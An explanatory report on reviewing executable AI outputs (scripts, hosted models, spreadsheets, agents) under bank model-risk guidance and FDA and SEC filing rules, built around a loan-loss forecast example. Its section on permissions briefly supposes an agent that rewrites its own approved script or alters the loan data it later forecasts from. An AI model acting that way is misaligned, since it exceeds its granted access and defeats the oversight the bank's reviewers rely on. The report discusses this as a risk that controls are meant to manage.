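# Reviewing AI outputs that run: code, models, spreadsheets and agents before bodies built to review documents

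## What a document review can and cannot establish about something that runs

In a document review, people read a fixed record and decide whether others may rely on it. Bank model validators, drug and device regulators, auditors and securities filing offices all work largely this way. They usually review a *static artifact*, a fixed file that people read but nobody runs, such as a memo, a PDF or a printed table. Because the file doesn't change after approval, one careful reading can suffice for as long as the facts behind it hold.

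Bodies built to review documents now also receive many *executable outputs* from AI systems, meaning outputs that act when someone runs them. An executable output may be code, a statistical or AI model, a spreadsheet whose cells recalculate, or an agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions through other programs to finish a task. A committee can still read an executable output, but it is reading a *snapshot*, the state of the output at the moment of review. Approving a snapshot establishes less than approving a memo does.

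### Where behaviour comes from

What a program does when it runs depends on its code, its inputs (the data it receives), its settings (choices the code leaves open, such as a cut-off value) and its *dependencies* (the outside software, data or services it needs to run). One possible dependency is a hosted model, an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and that the program sends requests to over the internet. The file that reaches a reviewer usually contains the code and little of the rest.

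*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains to lawyers that a program that consults anything outside itself, even the clock, may behave differently from one run to the next. For example, programs that draw statistical samples have long used the time of day to start their random number generators, and nobody can reproduce such a sample later unless the program treats the time as an explicit input. A subtler problem comes from libraries, the shared code that programmers borrow. A library can change so much between versions that the same line in a program that uses it does something different. The paper concludes that anyone who reviews code by reading it must also review much of the surrounding system, and needs some information about how the program will run.

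A program can depend on much more software than its files suggest. For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 complete projects, with a prompt that demanded every dependency and its version, and then tried each project on a clean machine. 205 projects ran as delivered. Forgotten packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, while ordinary bugs caused 50. In one machine-learning project that worked, the agent had listed three packages, the code used a fourth, and 52 loaded when the program ran. The success rate applies to the agents of 2025 and has probably changed since. The jump from three packages to 52 has little to do with AI, because packages require other packages, and a human programmer who picked the same three would have loaded much the same set.

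### A loan-loss forecast

Suppose an AI agent prepares a loan-loss forecast, which estimates how much a bank will lose on loans that borrowers fail to repay. It gives the bank's review committee a 12-page memo, a workbook, a 600-line script that calls a hosted language model, and a request to rerun the whole process every month. The example is realistic. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company gave its hosted agents skills for creating spreadsheets and Word documents on 16 October 2026, and a week later it let customers schedule recurring tasks for them.

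The memo explains the method and states the forecast. The workbook holds the loan balances and the totals. For each borrower, the script sends the loan officer's latest notes, some of them scanned, to the language model, which returns a risk grade. The script looks up the chance of default for that grade, multiplies it by the amount owed and by the share the bank does not expect to recover, and adds up the results.

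On one $2 million loan, the bank would expect to lose 40% in a default. The expected loss is $16,000 if the model returns grade 3, which carries a 2% chance of default, and $48,000 if it returns grade 4, which carries a 6% chance. The loan, the notes, the workbook and all 600 lines of the script are identical in both cases.

| What shapes the monthly figure | In the loan-loss package | What the committee has | Who can change it after approval |
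|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The script and the workbook's formulas | All of it | Anyone who can save to the folder |
| Inputs | Loan balances and officers' notes | This month's only | The bank, every month, by design |
| Settings | Default rates for each grade; the instruction sent to the model | Whatever the script spells out | Staff who maintain the forecast |
| Dependencies | Packages that open the workbook and do the arithmetic | A few names | The packages' maintainers and the bank's IT staff |
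| Hosted model | The model that grades borrowers | A name | The provider |

The request to rerun the forecast every month is the easiest part of the package to approve without scrutiny, and it changes what the committee is approving. Beyond the single figure in the memo, the committee would be accepting a procedure that will run on loans and notes that do not exist yet.

### Three ways an approval can miss

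The committee may read the script and still fail to foresee its behaviour. A line that skips any borrower whose notes are missing may look like routine tidying, but it makes the bank expect no loss on the borrowers it knows least about. Professional reviewers miss such things too. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop the agent's older reasoning once, to save cost. A bug made the agent drop it again at every later turn, and users complained that the agent was forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer over the faulty change again. The model Opus 4.7 found the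 bug when it was given the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Better reviewers with more context therefore do catch more, but there are also limits in principle on predicting behaviour from code.

An approval also fails when the copy that runs is not the copy the committee read. In the bank, an analyst might correct a date format two days after the meeting and save the script under its old name, and the monthly job would then run the changed script. Reading the approved copy more closely would not reveal the change. Kroll and colleagues note that even when an authority publishes a rule, people can still wonder whether officials used it in their case. Their clearest example is a lottery program that gives each entrant a random number and picks the lowest. Anyone may inspect the code, but a second run produces different numbers, so the code cannot confirm that it chose the announced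 winners. The program's own logs cannot confirm this either, because someone can rewrite them.

Finally, the right copy can run and behave differently because something around it has changed. This is common with hosted models. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary software libraries, which have version numbers and are tested and adopted deliberately by developers. A provider can change a hosted model's behaviour while its name and internet address stay the same. Some changes are accidental. In August 2025, routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4. The errors were one of three infrastructure bugs that at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

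Improvements to a model can also change its outputs. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened both models' understanding of images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a bank was sending scanned notes to either model, its grades could have shifted that day, probably for the better, but the committee had based its approval on the old grades. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that it regularly points at a newer model, most recently on 24 November, and it recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production work instead. Following that advice avoids one source of change, but it would not have prevented the change in September, because that fix reached customers who had asked for GPT-6 Sol by name.

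It can be hard to tell whether a system has changed. Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a silent update, but chance could also explain the result, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand through a web page, and identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A committee with two different grades for the same borrower's notes would have the same difficulty telling an update from chance.

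An AI product can change while its model stays the same. During the Claude Code trouble of spring 2026, the service that programmers call directly was unaffected. Besides introducing the bug, Anthropic had lowered the default for how long the agent reasons and had added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists other parts that can change, including the stored wording of prompts and the collection of documents that a system searches for its answers. A change in any of these can alter a regulated product even if its own code is untouched. Makers of the tools that agents call have also changed those tools after users approved them. A provider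 can also withdraw a service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* (2026) gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for prompts that customers had stored with the company. A script that fetched its instruction from there would stop working, and that failure would be hard to overlook.

These failures need different remedies, so they should be kept separate. More skilled reading leaves less behaviour unforeseen. Comparing the running file with the approved one exposes a switched copy, but the two files still match when only the hosted model has changed, so someone has to keep checking results to notice that change.

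### The gap between checking and using

The underlying weakness has long been known in computer security as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* defines it as a product checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change between the check and the use and invalidate the check.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a classic race condition. A program with full control of a Unix computer has to save data for an ordinary user. It first confirms that the user may write to the file /tmp/X, then opens /tmp/X and writes the data. Between those two steps, an attacker deletes the file and makes /tmp/X another name for the system's password file, so the program overwrites the password file even though its check of the original file was correct.

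Bishop and Dilger identified two conditions for the flaw. First, some time must pass between a check and an action that relies on it. Second, during that time, someone untrustworthy must be able to make the check's assumption false, either by making the name refer to a different object or by altering the object itself.

The loan-loss forecast easily meets the first condition, since the committee's approval is the check and every monthly run is a use. An attacker on Unix has only a brief interval between check and use, whereas the committee's interval is weeks long at the first run and grows with each one after that. The forecast also relies on names, as the Unix programs do. The scheduled job finds the script by its file name, and the script finds the model by a name whose meaning the provider controls. Unix programs can avoid a switched name by holding a direct handle to the file they checked.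 A bank can do something similar for its script by recording exactly what the file contained, but it can't do this for a model that it can reach only by name.

A check can go stale without an attacker's involvement. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces a large failure at Amazon's cloud business to a stale check. Several copies of a program apply plans that tell other computers where to find a database service. Each copy checks once, before starting, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October 2025, one copy was unusually delayed, and another finished applying a much newer plan while the first was still working. The delayed copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its earlier check was by then out of date. A clean-up step deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the service with no addresses. Database errors lasted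 almost three hours, and the resulting problems continued into the next afternoon. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that AI agents can have the same flaw when they check a file or a response that changes before they act on it.

### What a fixed record does well

The memo is still useful. A bank can archive it and compare it with next year's, and a director who has never written code can read it and object that 40% is too low a loss on an unsecured loan. If the forecast fails, the memo shows which assumptions somebody signed. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat such record-keeping as the basis for meaningful review, both of single decisions and of the process that produced them. Reading the script also helps. Kroll and colleagues grant that an analyst can learn from code alone what data a program takes in, what kind of output it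 can produce and where it treats some cases differently from others, which suggests what to test. If engineers have designed a program for the purpose, analysts can also prove that a property holds for every possible input; the aviation industry has used such methods to make sure that guidance software never crashes. Some filing authorities are so committed to a fixed record that they ban executable files from submissions.

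## Working out what is under review and which rules cover it: the case of bank models

Before the bank's committee can decide how to review the loan-loss forecast, it needs a list of everything that could change the monthly figure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks commonly keep a similar list, an inventory of their models, and a good one has enough information for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. A short entry may be enough for a formula that staff wrote and the bank controls. The forecast needs a longer one because people inside and outside the bank can change its parts separately.

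### An inventory for the loan-loss forecast

| Component | Entry for the forecast | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The 600-line script and the workbook's formulas, with a stored copy of each | Analysts who can save to the folder, and the agent if it can too |
| Model | The hosted model's name; the bank holds no copy of its weights | The provider |
| Prompt | The instruction that tells the model how to grade a borrower | Whoever maintains the script |
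| Settings | The default rate for each grade and the 40% loss share | Credit risk staff |
| Data | Loan balances and officers' notes, and the system that holds each | Loan officers and operations staff, every day |
| Tools | The programs the agent can call to query the loan database, run code and write spreadsheets | The bank's IT staff and the tools' makers |
| Permissions | Read access to the loan database; write access to the forecast folder | System administrators |

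A real inventory would put people's names in the last column, since "credit risk staff" can't answer a telephone.

Whoever fills in the first row has to settle an ambiguity in the request to rerun the whole process every month. If a scheduler runs the saved script, the code stays the same until somebody edits it. If the agent starts from scratch each month, it may write a different script, and the committee will learn little about next month's code by reading this month's.

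Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get in a document review. An agent that can write to the forecast folder can replace its own script. With write access to the loan database, it could alter the balances it later uses in the forecast.

The model row has only a name because the provider keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves. A bank that ran an openly published model on its own computers could store the weights and control when they change. The bank can still search its inventory for the name to find which systems one change by the provider could affect at once, such as those that screen payments for fraud or answer customers, if they also use the provider's model.

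The entry should also give the forecast's purpose. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists what a bank may record: what a system is and is not designed to do, who may start it, which data it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. If the entry gives the purpose as estimating losses across the loan book, a loan officer who uses the grades to refuse credit has plainly gone beyond what the committee approved.

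### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American supervisors call this field *model risk management*. Its standard text for 15 years was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under severe stress.

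On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with much shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by another law firm, Orrick, reports that the old guidance was meant mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion. Banks had complained that supervisors applied the old text more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin in which the agency had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

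The agencies cut much of the guidance's technical detail, including, according to Orrick, the discussion of how to verify computer code. Validators must still assess how developers built a model, which gives them a reason to read its code, but the guidance no longer describes that work. It also puts less weight on keeping validators and developers in separate reporting lines, on the view that the rigour of a review matters more than who reports to whom.

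### How validation works

Model validation is an expert check that a quantitative model is soundly built and performs as intended. How much checking a model needs depends partly on its *materiality*, which combines its exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A bank may do little more than identify and monitor an immaterial model. A forecast of losses across a whole loan book would have high exposure and an important purpose, so we will assume for now that the guidance covers the entire forecast.

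The guidance relies on *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective experts. They need enough expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to have them fixed. SR 11-7 had described this as a combination of incentives, competence and influence. For the loan-loss forecast, the challenger should understand both credit and language models, and should not be the person who asked the agent for the forecast. Standing is harder to secure because nobody at the bank can make the provider alter the hosted model. The challenger can only change the prompt, switch to another model or refuse to use the grades.

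Validation has three parts. One, an assessment of *conceptual soundness*, covers the model's design, its assumptions, its data and the developer's own tests. In the forecast, the default rates need the closest scrutiny, because a 2% rate that the bank measured on borrowers whom loan officers placed in grade 3 may not hold for borrowers whom a language model places there. The agencies accept that theory is a poor guide to some models, and suggest that it is more practical to compare such a model with others or measure how it reaches its results. The bank could ask experienced credit officers to grade a few hundred borrowers without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets.

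*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the language model puts 500 borrowers in grade 3, and that grade implies a 2% yearly default rate, the bank would expect 10 defaults in a year. Thirteen defaults would be unremarkable, because chance alone would typically move the count by about three even if defaults were independent. Twenty-four would need an explanation, perhaps a recession or grades that were too generous.

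Such evidence arrives slowly. The bank can't fully score the grades it gave in January until the following January. If the provider changes the model in May, every completed result until the next May will be for the old version. A statistical formula that the bank leaves unchanged for three years doesn't have this problem, because all the results are for the same formula.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. The agencies' list mostly covers changes outside the model. A bank with a hosted model also has to check whether the model itself has changed. It can do this without waiting a year for defaults, by having the model regrade a fixed set of old notes each month to see whether the grades change.

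Validation generally comes before first use, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the committee could let the new forecast run beside the old one for two quarters and keep the old one's figure in the accounts.

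Vendors often keep their code, data or methods secret, but the agencies still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, to monitor it and to compare its outputs with outcomes. Validators should also evaluate any customisation by the bank. A bank can do this for a credit score whose maker supplies a technical report and years of results. It is harder for a general-purpose language model, because the developer trained it on a vast body of text for no particular bank and is unlikely to have results for grading this bank's borrowers. The bank would have to produce most of the evidence itself, starting with the effect of its own prompt.

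### Which parts of the forecast count as a model

The guidance probably does not cover the whole forecast. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative "method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet. They also exclude deterministic rule-based processes and software, which always give the same output for the same input, if no such theory underlies their design or use. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI.

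| Part of the package | Does the April 2026 guidance cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Totals in the workbook | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Script that looks up rates and multiplies | Arguable | Deterministic software, but a financial theory of expected loss lies behind it |
| Default rate for each grade | Probably, if the bank estimated the rates statistically | A statistical method that produces estimates |
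| Language model that grades borrowers | No | Generative AI |
| Agent that wrote the package and may rerun it | No | Agentic AI |

A bank that classifies the package piece by piece could therefore validate only the default rates. It would skip the agent and the workbook the agent wrote, although mistakes in simple spreadsheet formulas can be expensive. It would also skip the grading step, where a difference of one grade can triple a loan's expected loss. The guidance would cover that step if the bank replaced the language model with a traditional scoring formula based on a borrower's debts and income, even though the grades would feed the same calculation.

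There is a good argument for classifying the forecast as a whole. The definition covers a "system, or approach" as well as a method, and the whole forecast applies a theory of credit loss to data to produce an estimate on which the bank will act. The exclusion of arithmetic depends on the calculation, not the file type, so a workbook that fits a statistical curve to past defaults can still be a model. On this reading, the validators would treat the language model as one component and ask whether its grades are good enough for the forecast. The other reading also has support, because the agencies confine their principles to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and they give no rule for a system that combines these with a language model. A bank could also argue that its method isn't "complex", a word that was not in the 2011 definition, since the agencies don't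 say how complex a method must be.

The whole-system reading is better for a committee because it covers the figure that people will rely on. It also means a developer can't avoid validation by moving the hardest judgement into the one component that would otherwise be exempt.

### How much the exclusion matters

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because it is new and changing rapidly. But in the same footnote they wrote that a bank's risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance leaves out.

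That reason has some force. American Banker's article criticizes the outcome but acknowledges that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment. A compliance blog, Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, says that putting an assistant that drafts policy summaries through model validation produces paperwork and little assurance. Neither point applies well to the loan-loss forecast, because it produces a number that the bank can compare with defaults, and validation was designed for that kind of output.

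Critics complain that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in chains, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input, so an error can pass through several of them before anyone sees it. American Banker's article proposes testing whether a bank can name the individual who answers for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

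The exclusion has less legal effect than it appears to, because the guidance doesn't bind banks even on the models it covers. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds a qualifier, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. All three agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that published a badly wrong loss forecast could not defend itself by saying that a language model had graded the borrowers. The exclusion matters more in practice, because validators and examiners have a common set of questions for a scoring formula, but in April 2026 the agencies gave them none for a language model that does the same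 job.

Other rules apply depending on what a system does. Regulatory Council gives the example of an AI assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. Whatever the bank calls the assistant, Regulation B requires a lender that turns an applicant down to give specific principal reasons, even if its model is complex. The rule would also cover the loan-loss forecast as soon as officers began refusing credit based on its grades. Information security standards apply to systems that use customer data, and guidance on third-party relationships applies to hosted models. The agencies are revising that guidance and in November extended the public comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

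### What examiners have been given since April

When the agencies issued the guidance, they said they planned to follow it "in the near future" with a request for information, a formal invitation for public comment. The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By early December 2026 there was no sign that they had issued it, so its questions are unknown. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that banks were relying on existing frameworks for AI and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

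Examiners did not wait for it and had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

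The OCC's framework of 4 November does the most to fill the gap. It uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest. The OCC suggests that examiners consider the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, and give less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. The loan-loss agent moves no money, but a wrong forecast could leave the bank with too little set aside for losses, so an examiner would have reason to review the agent closely.

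The framework treats some of the older validation principles as useful and lets banks adapt them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, banks can adjust the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and whether it relies on a third party's continuously updated model. These features distinguish the language model from a scoring formula. A bank may also reassess each use after a material change, meaning one large enough to call for a new review.

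The framework is written for OCC examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners could therefore ask a national bank and a state-chartered bank different questions about identical loan-loss forecasts.

### Britain's broader definition

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets a broader scope. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so a system that reads an officer's notes and returns a risk grade can qualify. The statement does not exclude generative AI. The authority also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions, even when these are not models. Under that approach, it would be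 much harder for the loan-loss package to escape review piece by piece.

SS1/23 also addresses *dynamic recalibration*, in which a model re-estimates its own parameters as new data arrive. Such a model changes without anyone deciding to change it, so a bank that reviews only its developers' edits will miss these changes.

Small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a review. Suppose the forecast re-estimates the default rate for grade 3 every month, and the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each time. A rule that requires review after any monthly move of a quarter of a point would never apply. After a year, the rate would have gone from 2% to 3.2%, and the expected loss on the $2 million loan from $16,000 to $25,600. The bank would catch this if it also compared each month's rate with the one its validators had approved. It can do that for the default rate, which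 is in its own files, but for the hosted language model, whose parameters it never sees, it can compare only the grades.

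## Choosing the form in which the work is filed

Once the bank's committee knows what makes up the loan-loss forecast, it has to decide how to receive each part. The 600-line script could arrive as a PDF, as a text file, in a bundle with all its packages, or as a web page with a button that runs it. The choice limits every later step of the review, because the committee can't rerun the forecast if it accepts only a PDF and may never see the code if it accepts only a web page. Some public authorities made this choice long ago for everyone who files with them and have generally preferred files that don't run.

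### Why filing systems restrict files that run

One reason is security. A filing office opens files from thousands of strangers, and a program that can calculate a loan loss can also delete files or copy data.

Archiving also affects the choice of form. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may need to open a drug application decades after approving the drug, when the software the application relied on has disappeared. According to the FDA's *Requesting and Accepting File Formats Outside of the eCTD File Format Specifications* (2023), the agency's drug centre uses only public, openly documented and non-proprietary formats for its electronic records. An applicant who sends a file the agency can't archive must add an archivable version with the same information, and that version serves as the record. The applicant needs approval in advance if reviewers would have to install software to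 use the material.

Open formats also give readers equal access, since nobody has to buy a particular company's software to read the record. This matters especially at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because any investor can read company filings on its public system, EDGAR.

An archivable copy can hold everything in a report, but a program converted to a static document can no longer be run directly. A director could follow the rule for each grade in a PDF of the loan-loss script. To run the script, somebody would have to copy the text back out, and a small copying error can change the result. In Python, a common programming language, the spaces at the start of a line determine which lines are repeated for every loan. If the copy drops the spaces before the line that adds each loss to the total, the script may still run but count only the last loan. A printed table of results,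 or a spreadsheet printed without its formulas, loses more because it gives answers only for the inputs its author chose.

The FDA accepts source code. By February 2025, its *Specifications for File Format Types Using eCTD Specifications* (2025) allowed Excel workbooks and scripts in the statistical languages R and SAS. (The eCTD, or electronic Common Technical Document, is the standard format for drug applications.) R packages were harder to send. An R package is a folder of code, documentation and settings that R installs as a unit. People usually send it as a compressed file, but the FDA then accepted .zip files only for grouping large sets of electrocardiogram data. A drug company therefore had no ordinary way to send an in-house package that its scripts needed to run.

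### Sending R packages as text

A working group of drug companies and FDA staff at the R Consortium, a non-profit, looked for a way around this. The group sends the agency test applications, which it calls pilots, that use simulated data, and it publishes all the materials. For the first two pilots it used pkglite, a tool that packs the files of one or more R packages into a single text file. The recipient runs pkglite again to restore the original folders. The R Consortium's *Expanded FDA eCTD File Format Support for R Packages* (2025) points out that people can read the text file directly and easily compare versions of it.

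Pilot 1 went through the FDA's electronic gateway on 22 November 2021. It included the scripts, the in-house package packed as text, and a reviewer's guide with instructions for setting up a computer. FDA staff installed the packages, reran the scripts and reproduced the results, according to the R Consortium's *Successful R-based Test Package Submitted to FDA* (2022). They also wrote their own R programs as an independent check. After one round of corrections, the agency sent its final letter on 14 March 2022. The in-house package still worked after being filed as text because the reviewers had a tool to restore its structure and instructions for setting up the rest of the environment.

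Pilot 2 was an interactive application made with Shiny, an R tool that turns an analysis into a web page with menus and filters. Reviewers could use it to answer questions that no printed table would, but this interactivity caused a new problem. The group intended the filter that selects a subgroup of patients to change only a survival graph. A wrongly set option made it silently change the rest of the application too (Rickert, 2023, *Minutes 2023-03-03*).

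The bug mattered because the application also displayed p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if the drug had no effect. Someone who tests a useless drug in 20 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold will, on average, find one apparent success. Paul Schuette of the FDA told the group that nothing interactive should produce a p-value. The agency finished reviewing a corrected version in September 2023.

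For Pilot 3, the group added the programs that prepare the trial data for analysis, so reviewers could rerun more of the calculation. It also sent its in-house package as a compressed file, an alternative to pkglite (Leng and Laxamana, 2024, *News from R Submissions Working Group*). Much of the FDA's feedback on the three pilots concerned documentation, including the computing environment, the packages each program needed and the warnings a reviewer should expect.

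The FDA then changed its rules with a new list of file types, dated 20 August 2025 in its *eCTD Submission Standards for eCTD v3.2.2 and Regional M1* (2025). Companies may now send a whole R package as a .zip file, as well as files in several of R's own data and documentation formats.

A .zip file also preserves the names of the files inside it. Some files in an R package, such as DESCRIPTION, need exact names, but the gateway changes capital letters in file names to lower case, according to *Minutes 2025-08-01* (Nantz, 2025). However, a reviewer has to unpack a .zip before reading any of it, while a pkglite bundle opens in any text editor.

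### Pilot 4: sending the environment with the program

In each of these pilots, reviewers had to install R and the right packages themselves. For Pilot 4, the working group tried to spare them that work by preparing the Shiny application from Pilot 2 in two forms. One runs inside a web browser, and the other runs in a *container*, which packs a program together with the libraries and settings it needs. The group filed the browser version in September 2024 and both versions in June 2025.

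The browser version uses WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run code from languages they don't normally understand. The browser keeps this code apart from the rest of the computer, which reduces the security risk. The R Consortium's *Pilot 4 Learning Session Notes* explain how it works:

1. The developers convert the application into files that a browser can run.
2. The reviewer unpacks the files and starts a small web server on their own computer, because browsers' security rules don't let such an application run when someone simply opens its file.
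3. The reviewer visits a local web address.
4. The browser downloads the R packages from an outside repository, which can take a minute or longer, and displays the application.

The last step meant the FDA did not hold everything the application needed, so a change at the repository could alter or break it.

Conversion also changed the program. Two packages from Pilot 2 did not work with WebAssembly at the time, so the developers rewrote the filters without them. FDA reviewers noticed that parts of the application looked different. When a company converts a program for filing, reviewers need evidence that the converted version gives the same results as the one the company used.

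For the container version, the group used Docker, a common container program. *A Whole New (Open) World*, a set of slides by the pilot's leader, Eric Nantz of Eli Lilly, shows that the reviewers had to build the container themselves from a text file of instructions. This meant downloading and installing packages, which failed at first. Nantz (2025), in *Minutes 2025-07-11*, recorded that Docker often crashed on the reviewers' computers, that some packages would not install and that some repositories could not be reached. Nantz had seen none of these faults in extensive tests on simulated Windows computers, which lacked the agency's own security settings.

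The browser version ran after reviewers corrected some file names by hand. The group later found that an old publishing tool at the drug company Genentech had replaced the underscores in those names with hyphens. The reviewers eventually tried both versions in about 15 computing environments. The browser version worked well overall, and a guide written by the group helped the reviewers fix the remaining faults in the container version.

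By then the agency's security policy had become a bigger obstacle. On Windows, Docker relies on Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs. Nantz (2025) recorded in *Minutes 2025-12-05* that FDA reviewers could no longer install WSL. Attackers had recently slipped malicious packages into popular software repositories, which had made people wary of letting the agency's internal networks download software from such repositories.

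In February 2026, according to *Minutes 2026-02-06* (Nantz, 2026), the FDA reviewer Hye Soo Cho said that the agency had resolved its earlier restrictions on Docker, although new users still needed approval from its IT staff. Nantz used an AI summary to help prepare the minutes, so they may not convey Cho's meaning exactly.

The R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026) summarises the findings the FDA sent in May 2026. Agency staff reviewed both versions successfully and found no major problems with WebAssembly. However, they needed renv, an R tool that restores particular package versions, to build the browser application, and a web server to view it. WebAssembly therefore did not remove the need to reproduce the applicant's computing environment.

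The findings on Docker were less favourable. WSL may not be permitted on every FDA computer, and the agency doesn't support Docker Desktop, the usual Windows version, on its laptops without a paid licence or Docker's community edition. Container builds also performed inconsistently. The FDA concluded that containers still need some manual setup and may not yet be robust enough for regulatory submissions. Part of this problem is specific to the agency's laptops and would not affect a bank that already runs containers on its own servers. But any reviewer who builds a container from instructions still depends on the same downloads.

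The agency could avoid laptop setup by running submissions on a central server that reviewers reach over the internet. The working group discussed this in February 2026, but Gabriel Krotkov of the FDA thought the office that reviews drug statistics was unlikely to adopt one soon.

### Ordinary submissions are harder to run

Real drug applications have gone less smoothly than the pilots. In June 2026 Cho said that she could rebuild the environment and run the code for only about 10% of the R submissions she had reviewed (Nantz, 2026, *Minutes 2026-06-05*). That is one reviewer's estimate, but her colleagues described similar problems, including in-house packages that would not install, file paths that exist only on Linux computers and complex scripts with nested functions. Some companies had cited the pilots to justify using R, although the pilots used a small public data set and far fewer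 packages than a typical submission.

FDA reviewers increasingly ask companies that submit in R for the same analysis in SAS, which the reviewers know better. The R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026) recommends that companies first test their code in a clean environment like the reviewer's, ideally a standard Windows one. This resembles the clean-machine test that Vangala and colleagues applied to AI-written projects. The advice matters more now that language models help write the code, because they make it easier to produce programs that are needlessly complicated or depend on hidden settings. Schuette suggested that companies send a bare version that calculates the key results, without the code that only formats tables.

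### The SEC's plan to make a program part of the filing

For the FDA, a program is supporting material for an application. In April 2010 the SEC (2010) proposed making one part of the official disclosure to investors. The proposal concerned asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans such as mortgages. Each deal has a *waterfall*, a set of rules for dividing the money that comes in each month. In a simple deal, class A is first in line and class C receives whatever is left:

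| Order of payment | Amount due | If borrowers pay $10 million | If borrowers pay $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| Class B | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Class C | The remainder | $1 million | $0 |

If payments fall by 30%, class A still gets all its money and class C gets none. Real waterfalls also have conditions. For example, a contract might divert class C's money to class A once loan losses pass 5%. The written description might not specify whether to use this month's losses or last month's. A programmer has to pick one, and an investor who runs the program can see which.

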